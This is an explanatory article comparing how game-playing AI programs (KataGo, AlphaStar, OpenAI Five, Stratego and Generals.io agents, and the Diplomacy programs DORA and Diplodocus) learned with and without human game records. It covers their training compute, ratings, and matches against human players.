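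Human games helped in developing KataGo's methods, although its networks never trained on them. According to KataGo's training history, the project grew out of Wu's earlier experiments with supervised learning, mostly on professional games. Global pooling and ownership prediction came directly from those experiments. Testing an idea on stored games takes much less computation than running self-play from scratch for each variant, so human records had already saved computation before KataGo's first training run.

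### What KataGo has learned from since

KataGo's next major run lasted from December 2019 to June 2020. It surpassed the 2019 program after 12 to 14 days on 28 GPUs, or about one GPU-year. The developers then continued the run on up to 46 GPUs, bringing the total to 157 training days and roughly 18 GPU-years.

For the first 117 days, KataGo used no outside data, and its best network reached a rating of 1687, compared with 908 for the final 2019 network. Over the next month, the developers tried limited uses of external data along with other changes, but the rating showed no visible improvement. It was 1698 on day 129, 1680 on day 136 and 1690 on day 145. The developers then reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the network's weights, and they credit that change with a rise to 1919. This was not a controlled experiment, and the history does not specify how much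 of the external data came from human games.

KataGo's developers have kept using some external data in the public run that followed. They write that such data "is not necessary for reaching top levels of play", but that it gives mild benefits against some opponents and clearer ones when people use KataGo to analyse their own games, which often contain situations that never arise when the program plays itself. A network trained only on self-play can therefore be superhuman in ordinary games and still misjudge a position that an amateur reaches by making a mistake.

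An experiment with a Go problem shows how a program can use positions from people without copying their moves. Problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713, is often considered the hardest ever composed, and earlier Go programs failed to analyse it correctly. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes how Wu trained the final 2019 network for another week on 28 GPUs, with about 70% of its self-play games based on the problem. Most of these games began at random points in variations that people had analysed or that KataGo itself preferred. Wu never gave the network the moves or evaluations that people believed correct.

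By the end of the week, KataGo had rediscovered most of the surprising tactics that people had found, including one strange move that it settled on only in the last few days. It also found new moves in the main line. The best human analysis had Black winning by 3 points, while KataGo estimated that White would win by 1 or 2. Wu cautions that the solution may not be final. The extra training used human analysis to guide which positions to explore and relied on self-play for the rest. It took almost 200 GPU-days, more than a third of the computation of the entire 19-day run, mostly for a single problem.

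*Adversarial policies in Go* reports that since December 2022, KataGo's main run has also started some games from hand-written positions to correct a weakness that researchers had learned to exploit. Volunteers contribute computing power to this run. According to KataGo's training history, it continued from the strongest 2020 network, and its networks had become somewhat stronger by 2024. Reaching superhuman level no longer took much computation, but further computation was still improving the program.

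### The price of a strong program in 2026

Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo during a sabbatical, said in a May 2026 podcast interview with Dwarkesh, *Eric Jang*, that work which had taken DeepMind a team of scientists and millions of dollars now costs a few thousand dollars in rented computing power, partly because language models write the code. The figure is plausible. KataGo's 2019 run took about 12,300 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly 3,700 dollars at 30 cents per hour. That is almost a thousandth of the estimated cost of AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. The price of reaching a given level in Go fell this far while the largest AI training runs used more and more computing power.

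Jang recommends beginning with expert games, so his figure is not strictly for starting from zero. Searching with an untrained network wastes computation, and games between competent players quickly teach the network to judge positions near the end of a game. To avoid expert data, Jang suggests using about 50,000 random games on a 9×9 board, where even random play produces many realistic final positions. A network trained on both 9×9 and full-size boards can transfer much of what it learns on the smaller board to the larger one.

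Jang reports in the *AutoGo* code that the best model wins 77% of its games against a recent KataGo network. To judge from this result how much computation learning Go takes, we need to know what data the model started with, because a model trained on KataGo's published games also benefits from the computation used to produce them.

KataGo's developers think a single high-end consumer GPU could possibly train a superhuman program from scratch within a few months. Liu and Wang's QZero, which trained without search, used about three GPU-years. The range is wide because these programs differ in design and final strength.

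These improvements have also reduced how much computing power human games can save. Wu reports that the two-day ablation runs reached about the strength of human professionals, and two days on about 27 GPUs is about 54 GPU-days. Training DeepMind's 2017 network on human games probably took 192 GPU-days, though that network was larger and the GPUs were different. A program that started at professional strength by learning from human games would skip only about a tenth of KataGo's 19-day run. It could save more if the human games also sped up later learning, but neither KataGo's nor DeepMind's published runs tested this.

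Training a Go network on stored games still takes the least computing, but the games no longer have to be human. For a master's course in Paris, Cazenave gave students 500,000 games that ELF had played against itself at superhuman level. The students trained small networks on them by supervised learning, the method DeepMind had used on the KGS records, and entered the networks in weekly tournaments.

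## StarCraft II: strength with and without human replays

Go programs that trained without human games needed more computing power but still became superhuman. DeepMind's AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a video game about building and commanding armies. When it trained with human replays (recordings of games between people), it reached Grandmaster, the highest league of human players. Without them, it was weaker than the game's own "very easy" computer opponent (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*).

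In a standard match, two players each choose one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and buildings. Each player starts with a small base and a few workers, gathers resources, builds an army and researches new technology. A player who loses every building loses the game.

### Why random play teaches a program so little

AlphaGo Zero could start from random play because its search soon reached finished games. Go is also a game of perfect information, meaning that both players see everything. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2024) contrasts it with poker, where players must act without knowing their opponents' cards. StarCraft II is closer to poker, because players see only the enemy units that their own units can see.

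StarCraft II also runs in real time. A game lasts about ten minutes, with tens of thousands of time steps and thousands of actions. For each action, AlphaStar chooses what to do, which units should do it, where, and when to look at the game again. That makes about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step, compared with about 250 in Go. A game is scored only at the end, as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss.

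Vinyals and colleagues did not use tree search, which depends on predicting what will happen next and becomes unreliable when the predictions are poor. AlphaStar therefore had no equivalent of the search probabilities that gave AlphaGo Zero a separate training target for every move. It learned from game results, much like the 2016 AlphaGo in its self-play stage, with additional methods for identifying which actions had helped.

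A program that starts with random actions is very unlikely to find a sensible plan this way. Suppose a good opening requires 20 particular buildings and units in the right order, and a random player picks each one correctly one time in ten. The player would complete the opening once in 10²⁰ games. When two random players met, one would also rarely destroy all of the other's buildings, so they would learn little from the results of their games.

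The difficulty continues after a program has learned one way to play. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a program that fights well with ground units. If it starts building aircraft, it will control them badly and lose more often, so training pushes it back to ground units. To discover that aircraft are useful, it would have to build them and learn to control them over thousands of steps, even though nearly every attempt along the way would make its results worse.

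Strategies in StarCraft II can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a program that trains only against its latest self can keep changing strategy without improving. DeepMind therefore trained a league of programs. The main agents, one for each race, played against themselves and against earlier versions of all the programs, with extra games against those they had trouble beating. Other programs, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. By the end, the league contained almost 900 players.

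The league made the program less likely to forget how to beat its earlier versions. In a smaller experiment, self-play alone reached an Elo rating of 1519, close to the 1540 reached by mixing self-play with games against earlier versions. But against its most difficult past version, the program trained by self-play alone won 46% of games on average, compared with 71% for the mixture.

### What DeepMind did with the replays

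Vinyals and colleagues trained one network per race to predict players' actions in 971,000 replays. The players were in the top 22%, with a score above 3,500 on Match Making Rating (MMR), a measure similar to Elo from Blizzard, the game's maker. The networks were then trained further on 16,000 winning games by players rated above 6,200. This raised the Protoss network's win rate against the game's "elite" computer opponent from 87% to 96% in games where both sides played Protoss.

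Every program in the league started from these human-trained networks. DeepMind (2019) reports using no programs trained in earlier experiments. Unlike the 2016 AlphaGo's policy network, AlphaStar kept learning from human games after self-play began.

One continuing use was a penalty for drifting away from human play. A standard way to measure the difference between two sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

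$$D = \sum_a p(a)\,\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

where p(a) is the probability that the human-trained network gives to action a and q(a) is the probability from the network in training. Suppose the human-trained network builds aircraft 10% of the time. If the new network does so 5% of the time, D is about 0.02. If it has almost given up on them, at 0.1%, D is about 0.37. The penalty is therefore small for a shift in preference and much larger when the program abandons something that people do. This limits the narrowing that may have made AlphaGo's self-play copy a worse guide for its search.

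DeepMind also rewarded the main agents for following strategies taken from human games. From each replay, the researchers extracted the first 20 buildings and units and a record of which units, buildings and upgrades appeared during the game. In some training games, AlphaStar received this summary of one replay and earned extra reward for matching it. For the opening, the reward depended on the edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn AlphaStar's list of buildings and units into the human player's. Each kind of extra reward was active a quarter of the time. In other training games AlphaStar chose its own strategy, as it did when it played people online.

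The exploiters were periodically reset to the human-trained network, so they could look for new weaknesses with basic skills already in place instead of unlearning their last strategy.

### The ratings with and without human data

DeepMind tested AlphaStar on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, using anonymous accounts. After learning only from human replays, its average rating was 3,699, above 84% of human players. After 27 days of league training, it was in the top 0.5%. After 44 days, its ratings were 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg, which put it above 99.8% of ranked players.

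The rating after imitation alone was only about 200 points above the lowest rating in the replay set, even with the extra training on games by much stronger players. League training then added about 2,350 points. Human games were therefore a poor source of strength on their own, but the self-play that followed depended heavily on them, as Vinyals and colleagues showed by removing each use of human data:

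| Program | Elo |
|---|---|
| Opponent that never acts | 0 |
| Self-play without human data | 149 |
| Built-in "very easy" opponent | 418 |
| Built-in "elite" opponent | 603 |
| Imitation of human replays only | 936 |
| Self-play starting from the human-trained network | 1020 |
| The same, with the penalty for drifting from human play | 1400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1540 |

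Using human data in full raised the rating by 1,391 points, while adding the exploiters to the league raised it by 284, from 1,540 to 1,824.

By the Elo formula, the 333-point gap between the imitation-only program and the elite opponent corresponds to an 87% win rate, which matches the rate Vinyals and colleagues report for imitation before the extra training. By the same formula, the very easy opponent would beat the program trained without human data in more than 80% of games.

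Most of the benefit of self-play appeared only when human games continued to shape the training. Self-play that merely started from the human-trained network added only 84 points to imitation alone, while the penalty for drifting from that network added another 380 and the strategy rewards 140. Part of the reason may be that the program otherwise forgot strategies it had learned from people and had no easy way to find them again.

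The experiment was small compared with AlphaStar's main run. It used one map, only Protoss players and no exploiters, and each program trained for at most 10 billion steps. DeepMind's system processed about 50,000 steps per second for each program, so that training would take a little over two days, about a twentieth of the 44-day run. AlphaGo Zero also spent up to a day behind the program trained on human games. The low rating therefore doesn't show that a much longer run without human data would also fail. But after 10 billion steps the program was still weaker than the very easy opponent, which put it much further behind than AlphaGo Zero was at a comparable stage.

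The test opponents may also have made the gap look larger. They were programs trained to follow particular human strategies and league players that had all started from human replays. A program that had never encountered human play might do worse against them than against other opponents. However, the program without human data still benefited somewhat from the replays, because DeepMind had chosen its network design by testing how well different designs learned to imitate people.

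Human data may also have limited AlphaStar's final strength. Its interface let it select units anywhere on the map, which people can do less flexibly, but it did not seem to exploit this. Vinyals and colleagues attribute that to what it had learned from people. If learning from people can keep a program from using such an advantage, it could also keep it from discovering better strategies. AlphaStar's best rating, 6,275, was also slightly below the 6,336 that Dario Wünsch, a professional player on the team, averaged over 200 recent matches. A direct test would have been to remove, late in training, the penalty for departing from human play, but DeepMind did not report doing this.

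Even with human replays, AlphaStar took a lot of computing power to train. Each of the 12 programs in the league used 32 TPUs for 44 days, or about 46 TPU-years in total. This is close to the estimated 50 TPU-years for AlphaGo Zero's three-day run, though AlphaStar used a newer generation of chips. During matches, AlphaStar ran on a single consumer GPU.

### Dota 2: hand-written rewards in place of human games

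OpenAI, another AI company, built a program for a game of similar difficulty without using human games. In Dota 2, two teams of five players compete to destroy a building in each other's base, and each player controls a character called a hero. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which controlled all five heroes of a team. A game takes about 45 minutes, or 20,000 of the program's steps, with 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions at each step. As in StarCraft II, much of the map is hidden.

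OpenAI Five started from random play. It played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. The researchers gave it a shaped reward, so it earned or lost points for events such as collecting resources or losing a hero, as well as for winning or losing the game. Shaping makes exploration easier because a program that learns to gather gold is rewarded within seconds, long before it can win a game. Berner and colleagues say the additional rewards were important for successful training.

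OpenAI's team wrote the reward function at the start of the project, based on its members' knowledge of the game. It also scripted some decisions, including the order in which heroes bought items and learned abilities. Berner and colleagues point out that AlphaStar used statistics from human replays for similar decisions, such as the order of its buildings. People therefore supplied part of the long-term plan in both games, through written rules at OpenAI and records of human play at DeepMind.

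OpenAI also had to vary its training games without the replays that AlphaStar used for this purpose. It randomised the heroes and the items they bought so that the program would face many situations it might not have created itself.

Training OpenAI Five took about 770 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, so the total was about 6.7 × 10²² operations. OpenAI trained the program for 180 days spread over ten months, during which both the game and the program kept changing. The researchers then trained a second program, Rerun, from scratch with the final settings. Rerun used 150 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth as much, won more than 98% of its games against OpenAI Five, and was still improving when they stopped. Much of the original computation therefore went into developing the system while training it.

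In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the world champions, by two games to none. OpenAI then opened it to the public, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Human teams abandoned 3,140 of the 7,215 games they lost. Without those games, its win rate was 99.0%. OpenAI Five played a restricted version of Dota 2, with only 17 of the 117 heroes and a few items removed.

OpenAI Five makes it less likely that human records are necessary for long games with hidden information, but it doesn't show that such games can be learned from wins and losses alone. Berner and colleagues suggest that their methods could solve any two-team game of this type that can run in hundreds of thousands of copies at once, though they tested this only on Dota 2. StarCraft II probably meets that condition, since DeepMind ran 16,000 matches at a time for each of 12 programs, or 192,000 in total.

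### Stratego: hidden information without human games

The board game Stratego shows that hidden information does not by itself make human game records necessary. Each player has 40 pieces, including soldiers of different ranks, bombs and a flag, and tries to capture the opponent's flag. Players see where the enemy pieces stand but learn what a piece is only when it fights. Games can last up to 2,000 moves. Unlike StarCraft II, Stratego is turn-based, and a player has at most a few hundred legal moves each turn, so random play has a much better chance of finding useful moves.

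DeepMind's DeepNash learned Stratego from scratch by playing against itself (DeepMind, 2022). It aimed for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player using such a strategy cannot be beaten on average, even by an opponent who knows the strategy. This matters when information is hidden, because a player who always bluffs the same way becomes predictable.

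Plain self-play tends to cycle through strategies in such games. DeepNash avoided this by training with a penalty for moving away from a reference strategy. When training settled, the researchers replaced the reference with the latest version of DeepNash and trained again, repeating this until the reference stopped changing. AlphaStar's penalty was similar, except that its reference was a network trained on human games and stayed the same. Such a penalty can therefore stabilise self-play without human data, but it doesn't solve AlphaStar's other problem of finding sensible strategies in the first place.

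DeepNash won 97.1% of 800 games against the strongest Stratego programs and 84% of its games against human experts on the Gravon website, where it ranked third, according to *Stratego Master*. It did not use search.

In *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) judge that earlier Stratego efforts, which cost millions of dollars to train, had not reached the level of top humans. Their program, Ataraxos, cost a few thousand dollars. Actu Alt Plus' *Stratego, l'IA Ataraxos bat le champion pour 8 000 dollars* (2026) puts the cost at under 8,000 dollars. Ataraxos learned by self-play from 163 million games, according to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026).

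InternetUA's *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026) reports that the main training took 16 GPUs for a week, and that a second network took four more GPUs for four days. The total is 128 GPU-days, about a quarter of what KataGo's 2019 run took, though the GPUs may differ. Ataraxos played about 34 times fewer training games than DeepNash, which implies some 5.5 billion for DeepNash. A simulator that ran on GPUs and computed millions of moves per second made the games fast to generate. The researchers also changed the strategy in large steps early in training and smaller ones later, to keep it from cycling through the same strategies.

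The second network estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces are from how they have moved. During a game, Ataraxos uses these estimates to generate likely arrangements, plays out its candidate moves and chooses the move with the best results. Search had been difficult in Stratego because there are too many possible arrangements to consider them all.

Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Counting a draw as half a win, it scored 85%, which corresponds to a lead of about 300 Elo points. Twenty games give only a rough estimate of the lead, but there is little doubt that Ataraxos was stronger. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* adds that the program did not adapt between games, so Niemeijer could look for weaknesses throughout the series. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against players who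 challenged it.

### A real-time strategy game learned from wins and losses

Generals.io is much simpler than StarCraft II but shares several of its difficulties. Players expand their territory on a grid in real time, see only part of the map and try to capture the opponent's general. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained by self-play, with only wins and losses as the reward. Training took seven days on four GPUs. The program then beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18, and it led the weekly rankings in all ten weeks it played online.

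In a conference version of the same work, Straka and Schmid say that, unlike earlier methods, theirs did not use imitation of people, shaped rewards or a population of different players. AlphaStar's training had included imitation and a population, and OpenAI Five's had included shaped rewards.

A fast simulator probably made this possible. It produces more than 40 million frames per second on one GPU, so the program could play an enormous number of games before it became good. *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* reports 260 billion time steps of training. DeepMind's StarCraft II experiment without human data was limited to 10 billion, in a game with several hundred types of action and many more possible mistakes.

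## Diplomacy: self-play without human games among human players

Go, Stratego and StarCraft II matches have two sides, and one side's gain is the other's loss. Diplomacy, a board game published in 1959, has seven players, each commanding one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War. Only one player can win outright, but few get far without a rival's help.

The map has 75 provinces, and 34 of them contain supply centres. Each player starts with three or four units and the same number of centres. A player wins by holding 18 centres. On every turn, all players write an order for each of their units and reveal the orders together. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province, carry an army across water, or support another unit, including another player's. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province fails without support. A unit has about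 26 legal orders on average, and a player often has more than 10²⁰ combinations to choose from.

People normally negotiate between turns. Much of the AI research uses the "no-press" version, in which players exchange no messages and can signal their intentions only through their orders. Many games end in a draw, which researchers usually score by

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}$$

where C is the number of centres a player holds. If three survivors hold 17, 10 and 7 centres, they score 66%, 23% and 11%. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% each.

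### What the two-player guarantee covers

The idea of a Nash equilibrium, which DeepNash aimed for in Stratego, extends to any number of players. Zhang and colleagues write the condition, that nobody gains by changing strategy alone, as

$$u_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every } \pi_i$$

where u is player i's average result, π_i* is that player's equilibrium strategy and π₋ᵢ* stands for the equilibrium strategies of everyone else.

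When two players have opposed interests, this condition protects a player against any opponent. If player 1 keeps to the equilibrium, player 2 can't gain by departing from it. Player 2's gain would be player 1's loss, so player 1 can't lose from the departure. In a balanced game, player 1 therefore at least breaks even on average, however the opponent learned to play, so a program close enough to the equilibrium doesn't need to know how people play.

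The argument fails with three players, because one player's mistake can hurt another. In an invented example, Anna and Ben can take ground from Carla by attacking together, in the north or in the south. If they choose the same place, each gains 1 point and Carla loses 2. Otherwise nobody gains or loses. Both going north and both going south are equilibria. Copies of one program that train together will settle on one by chance, perhaps the south. If people go north, the program earns nothing as their ally, although its strategy is optimal among its own copies. More computing power would not help, because nothing in the rules makes north better than south.

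*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) uses the philosopher David Lewis's idea of a convention, a self-sustaining regularity that resolves a coordination problem. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) treats language as the clearest example. Programs that learned to cooperate through free-form messages without human data would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

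Self-play can still work without the guarantee. It produced superhuman play in six-player poker, where players have little reason to cooperate. Bakhtin and colleagues treat Dota 2 as a two-player game, because teammates share all their information. Researchers therefore had to test whether self-play from scratch would be good enough in Diplomacy.

### DORA, a program trained from scratch

In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a network, DipNet, on more than 150,000 human games and then continued with self-play. The self-play version did better among other self-play programs but worse among programs that imitated people. Because that version had started from human games, the result did not show what a program would learn without them.

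Two years later, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues at Facebook (now Meta) trained a program called DORA without human games or hand-written rewards (*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, 2021). AlphaZero's tree search is unsound when players move simultaneously, so they replaced it. On each turn, DORA's policy network proposes 50 combinations of orders per player, and its value network estimates how good the resulting positions are for each player. An algorithm called regret matching then runs for 256 rounds, shifting each player's probabilities towards orders that would have done better in earlier rounds. The final probabilities approximate an equilibrium for that turn, and both networks learn from the result.

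With so many combinations, the policy network can overlook a crucial one. In one game, an early version of the program, playing France, had a position that looked strong, but its human opponent, playing Austria, found one of the two actions, out of more than 4 million, that would destroy a French army. DORA therefore also tries variations on its best proposals, changing the orders of a few neighbouring units at a time. In tests this raised its Elo rating from 927 to 1023, while trying random combinations raised it only to 956.

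The researchers first tested DORA on a two-player variant, France against Austria, which keeps the full map and rules. Their five human opponents included the variant's top-ranked player on the website webDiplomacy, and all could practise against DORA beforehand. DORA scored 87% in 26 games against them, or 78% after a correction for luck in its own random choices. So a huge number of possible actions doesn't by itself make human games necessary. Training took about a week on 192 GPUs, 188 of which generated games. That is about 3.7 GPU-years, more than twice what KataGo's 2019 run used on the same type of chip.

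DORA was still far from an equilibrium. A program trained to exploit it won 90.5% of their games, or 85.8% when DORA also searched for extra orders during play. The two-player guarantee applies to an exact solution, but DORA beat top players without one.

In the full seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues played one copy of a program against six copies of another. One opponent was SearchBot, which combines networks trained on human games with a one-turn search and was introduced in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020).

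| One copy of | Among six copies of | Score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Program started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Program started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Program started from human games | 2.2% |

Six copies of DORA held SearchBot to 1.1%, which they could not have done if DORA were simply weak. The games between the two DORA runs are the best evidence that separate runs learn incompatible ways of playing. The runs differed only in their random starting point, yet each scored far below 14.3% when playing against copies of the other.

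Self-play from scratch might achieve more than DORA's 11.0% among human-like programs. Seven-player games are four to five times as long as games of the two-player variant, so the researchers used smaller networks and postponed the search for extra orders until late in training. In a separate run, adding that search for a short final stage raised the score against SearchBot from 3.5% to 8.0%.

The program that started from human games became worse with more self-play. Its score among SearchBots fell from 36.3% after 50,000 training updates to 28.4% after 300,000. Even these scores depended on keeping a human-trained network to propose the orders in its training games. When self-play could change the proposals, the score after 100,000 updates was 20.5%, compared with 34.3% when it could not.

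### Keeping self-play close to human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, had found a way to combine search with imitation, which Bakhtin and colleagues extended to self-play in 2022. They first trained a network on about 46,000 games from webDiplomacy, using only the moves of the higher-rated half of players. Its probabilities τ are the anchor policy. In the search, each player then maximises

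$$\tilde{u}_i = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda_i \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \parallel \tau_i)$$

The first term is the expected game result, and the second subtracts a penalty for departing from the anchor, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This penalty is largest for orders that people almost never give, unlike AlphaStar's, which compared the two policies in the opposite order.

After many rounds of the search, the probability of an action a approaches

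$$\pi_i(a) \propto \tau_i(a) \, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q_i(a)}{\lambda_i}\right)$$

where Q is the action's average result. In an invented example, people choose action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time, but B's average result is 0.25 and A's is 0.20. With λ at 0.1, the player chooses B 15% of the time. With λ at 0.01, it chooses B 94% of the time, and with λ at 0.0001 practically always.

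The 2022 program, Diplodocus, uses several values of λ. When it predicts what the players will do, it draws their λ from values between 0.0001 and 0.1, because some people play more like the anchor and others choose more carefully. For its own orders after the first turn, it uses 0.0001, so the penalty restrains those choices very little and mainly affects its predictions of the other players. Human play also influences which orders it considers, because a network trained under the penalty proposes them.

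Bakhtin and colleagues trained two versions, Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High, named for the smaller of the two λ values in their training. They compared both with programs that used human games in other ways, first in games among programs and then, for four of them, among people:

| Program | Use of human games | Score among programs | Score among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | start of training, then penalty | 29% | 26% |
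| Diplodocus-High | start of training, then penalty | 28% | 27% |
| DNVI-NPU | start of training, and proposals in training games | 20% | not tested |
| BRBot | training against a fixed imitation of people | 18% | 23% |
| DNVI | start of training only | 15% | not tested |
| HedgeBot | imitation plus search, no self-play | 14% | not tested |
| DORA | none | 13% | 13% |

All seven used the same network design. Training on human games without self-play gave a score of 14%, self-play without human games 13%, and self-play that merely started from human games 15%. The score reached almost 30% only with the penalty. Applying the penalty only during play, with networks that had learned from human games alone, brought little improvement. Applying it in self-play also trained the value network to judge positions on the assumption that the other players were competent and human-like.

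The scores among programs probably favour Diplodocus, because all eight baseline programs in that test built on imitation of people and five used Diplodocus's own search method, so the games with people are a better test.

### Two hundred games with people

The tournament had 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each of the 200 games had six people and one program, and each program played 50 games. All players were anonymous. The participants knew that one of the seven players was a program but not which one. The researchers paid them by the hour so that nobody would profit from colluding.

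Among the 43 people and programs with at least five games, Diplodocus-High ranked first by Elo rating, Diplodocus-Low third, BRBot sixth and DORA 32nd. The programs' scores have standard errors of three to four percentage points, so the 14-point gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the 4-point gap between Diplodocus-High and BRBot could be. Bakhtin and colleagues do not claim that Diplodocus is better than the best human players.

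DORA, trained by self-play without human games, was a roughly average player among people, although the same approach had beaten top players in the two-player variant. It averaged a score of 13%, and since the seven scores in a game add up to 100%, the people in its games averaged 14.5%.

Three expert players reviewed games from all four programs without knowing which was which. Each picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, though one called Diplodocus-Low "very weak" and another "exceptional". Their comments on DORA fit the theory. One wrote that it seemed to "misjudge what humans are likely to do" and did not allow for vindictiveness. As Turkey, it kept playing as if Russia would not attack. Another noted that it attacked too many players at once without allowing for them to turn against it.

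In Go, human game records supplied examples of good moves, and AlphaGo Zero learned to produce better ones. In Diplomacy, the records also showed which of several workable alliances human players prefer, how they signal an offer, and whether they take revenge when it doesn't benefit them. A program can't learn this by playing against copies of itself, however many games it plays. The records probably saved some computing power too, since Diplodocus did not need DORA's computationally intensive search for overlooked orders. Diplodocus was still not limited to human choices, and one expert saw Diplodocus-Low make moves that were unlike a person's and "outright stronger".

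### How much human data is enough

Research since 2022 suggests that very little human data can be enough. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) applies the same idea to simulated driving, where cars also have to anticipate one another. Self-play alone could produce aggressive drivers that threaded through narrow gaps. When the researchers trained the policy on some 60 years of simulated driving while keeping it close to 30 minutes of recorded human driving, it waited for others to pass and coordinated better with human proxies. Those 30 minutes were 0.04% of the available training data.

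Researchers use human proxies, which are programs that imitate people, because tests with real people are expensive. A proxy may miss some of the conventions people follow, and it learned from the same kind of data as the policy under test, so the driving result is weaker evidence than the Diplomacy tournament.

Other researchers try to do without human data by training a program with many different partners. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) did this in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, using self-play partners that had settled on different conventions. The resulting program coordinated better than earlier ones with people it had never played with. A program trained with many conventions can adapt to one it hasn't seen, which may be enough in two-player Overcooked, but nobody has yet shown that it is enough in a game as large as seven-player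 Diplomacy. For the cooperative card game Hanabi, *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) takes a middle course by encouraging methods that need few human games.

Recent Diplomacy programs mostly build on language models. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had off-the-shelf models play the version with messages, and found that a 24-billion-parameter model could reliably complete games without special training. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training language models to play the same version with reinforcement learning. These models have already learned English and something about how people bargain from text that people wrote, so they do not need Diplomacy records for either.

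## What is being compared when a program plays a human

A Go match has only one opponent, so its result seems easier to interpret than a program's score in Diplomacy, which depended on who else was playing. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui 5–0 and Lee Sedol 4–1. Both sides in each match had the same rules and time limits, but they differed in hardware, energy use and the number of games they had learned from.

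### The machines in the two matches

DeepMind ran AlphaGo on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs for its match against Fan Hui in October 2015. Fan Hui chose the time limits. Each player had an hour plus three 30-second periods in the five formal games, and only the 30-second periods in the five informal games. AlphaGo won all the formal games but only three of the informal ones. The two sides had agreed in advance that only the formal games would count.

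The faster, informal games may have suited Fan Hui better, but ten games are too few to show this. If the time limit made no difference, both of his wins would still fall among the informal games by chance more than one time in five.

The ten games against Fan Hui also connect the 2016 ratings to human strength. Silver and colleagues fixed his rating at 2908 and combined the ten results with games among programs whose ratings spanned thousands of points. Eight wins in ten imply a lead of 241 Elo points, and the version that played him was rated 232 points above him. But the score is consistent with a true winning rate anywhere from about 45% to 97%, which corresponds to anything from a slight deficit to a lead of more than 600 points.

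That uncertainty also applies to the smaller versions. On one machine with 8 GPUs, AlphaGo had a rating of 2890, about the same as Fan Hui's. With the same training but only one GPU, its rating was 2181, and by the Elo formula it would have won between one and two games in a hundred against him. Both versions had about 2 seconds per move, while Fan Hui's rating came from tournament games with much more time.

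Press reports gave three different accounts of the hardware AlphaGo used against Lee Sedol in March 2016. The Economist's *Showdown* (2016) reported 1,920 standard processors and 280 graphics chips. Business Insider's *Here's how much computing power Google DeepMind needed to beat Lee Sedol* gave 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips, citing the Nature paper on AlphaGo. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* described a program running on 48 processors and 8 graphics chips. All three pairs of numbers appear in the Nature paper, which came out before the match. The smallest pair is for the single-machine version, and the middle pair is for the version that played Fan Hui. The largest is for the biggest configuration in DeepMind's hardware study, which is probably the source of The Economist's figure.

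In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues state that the version that beat Lee ran on many machines with 48 TPUs instead of GPUs. This is the best evidence because it comes from the people who ran the match, and it agrees with a Google statement that Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* cites alongside the conflicting figures. DeepMind did not give the number of ordinary processors, which AlphaGo still needed for rollouts, so The Economist could be right about the 1,920 processors and wrong about the 280 graphics chips.

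### How many games each side had learned from

A person who plays ten games of Go a day will play about 110,000 in 30 years. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its first training run, about 45 times as many, and 29 million in its second, about 265 times as many.

Zero needed fewer games to surpass people than the final totals suggest. Halfway through the three-day run, after perhaps 2.5 million games, it passed AlphaGo Lee, which was already stronger than Lee Sedol. That is still more than 20 times the number of games in the 30 years of play.

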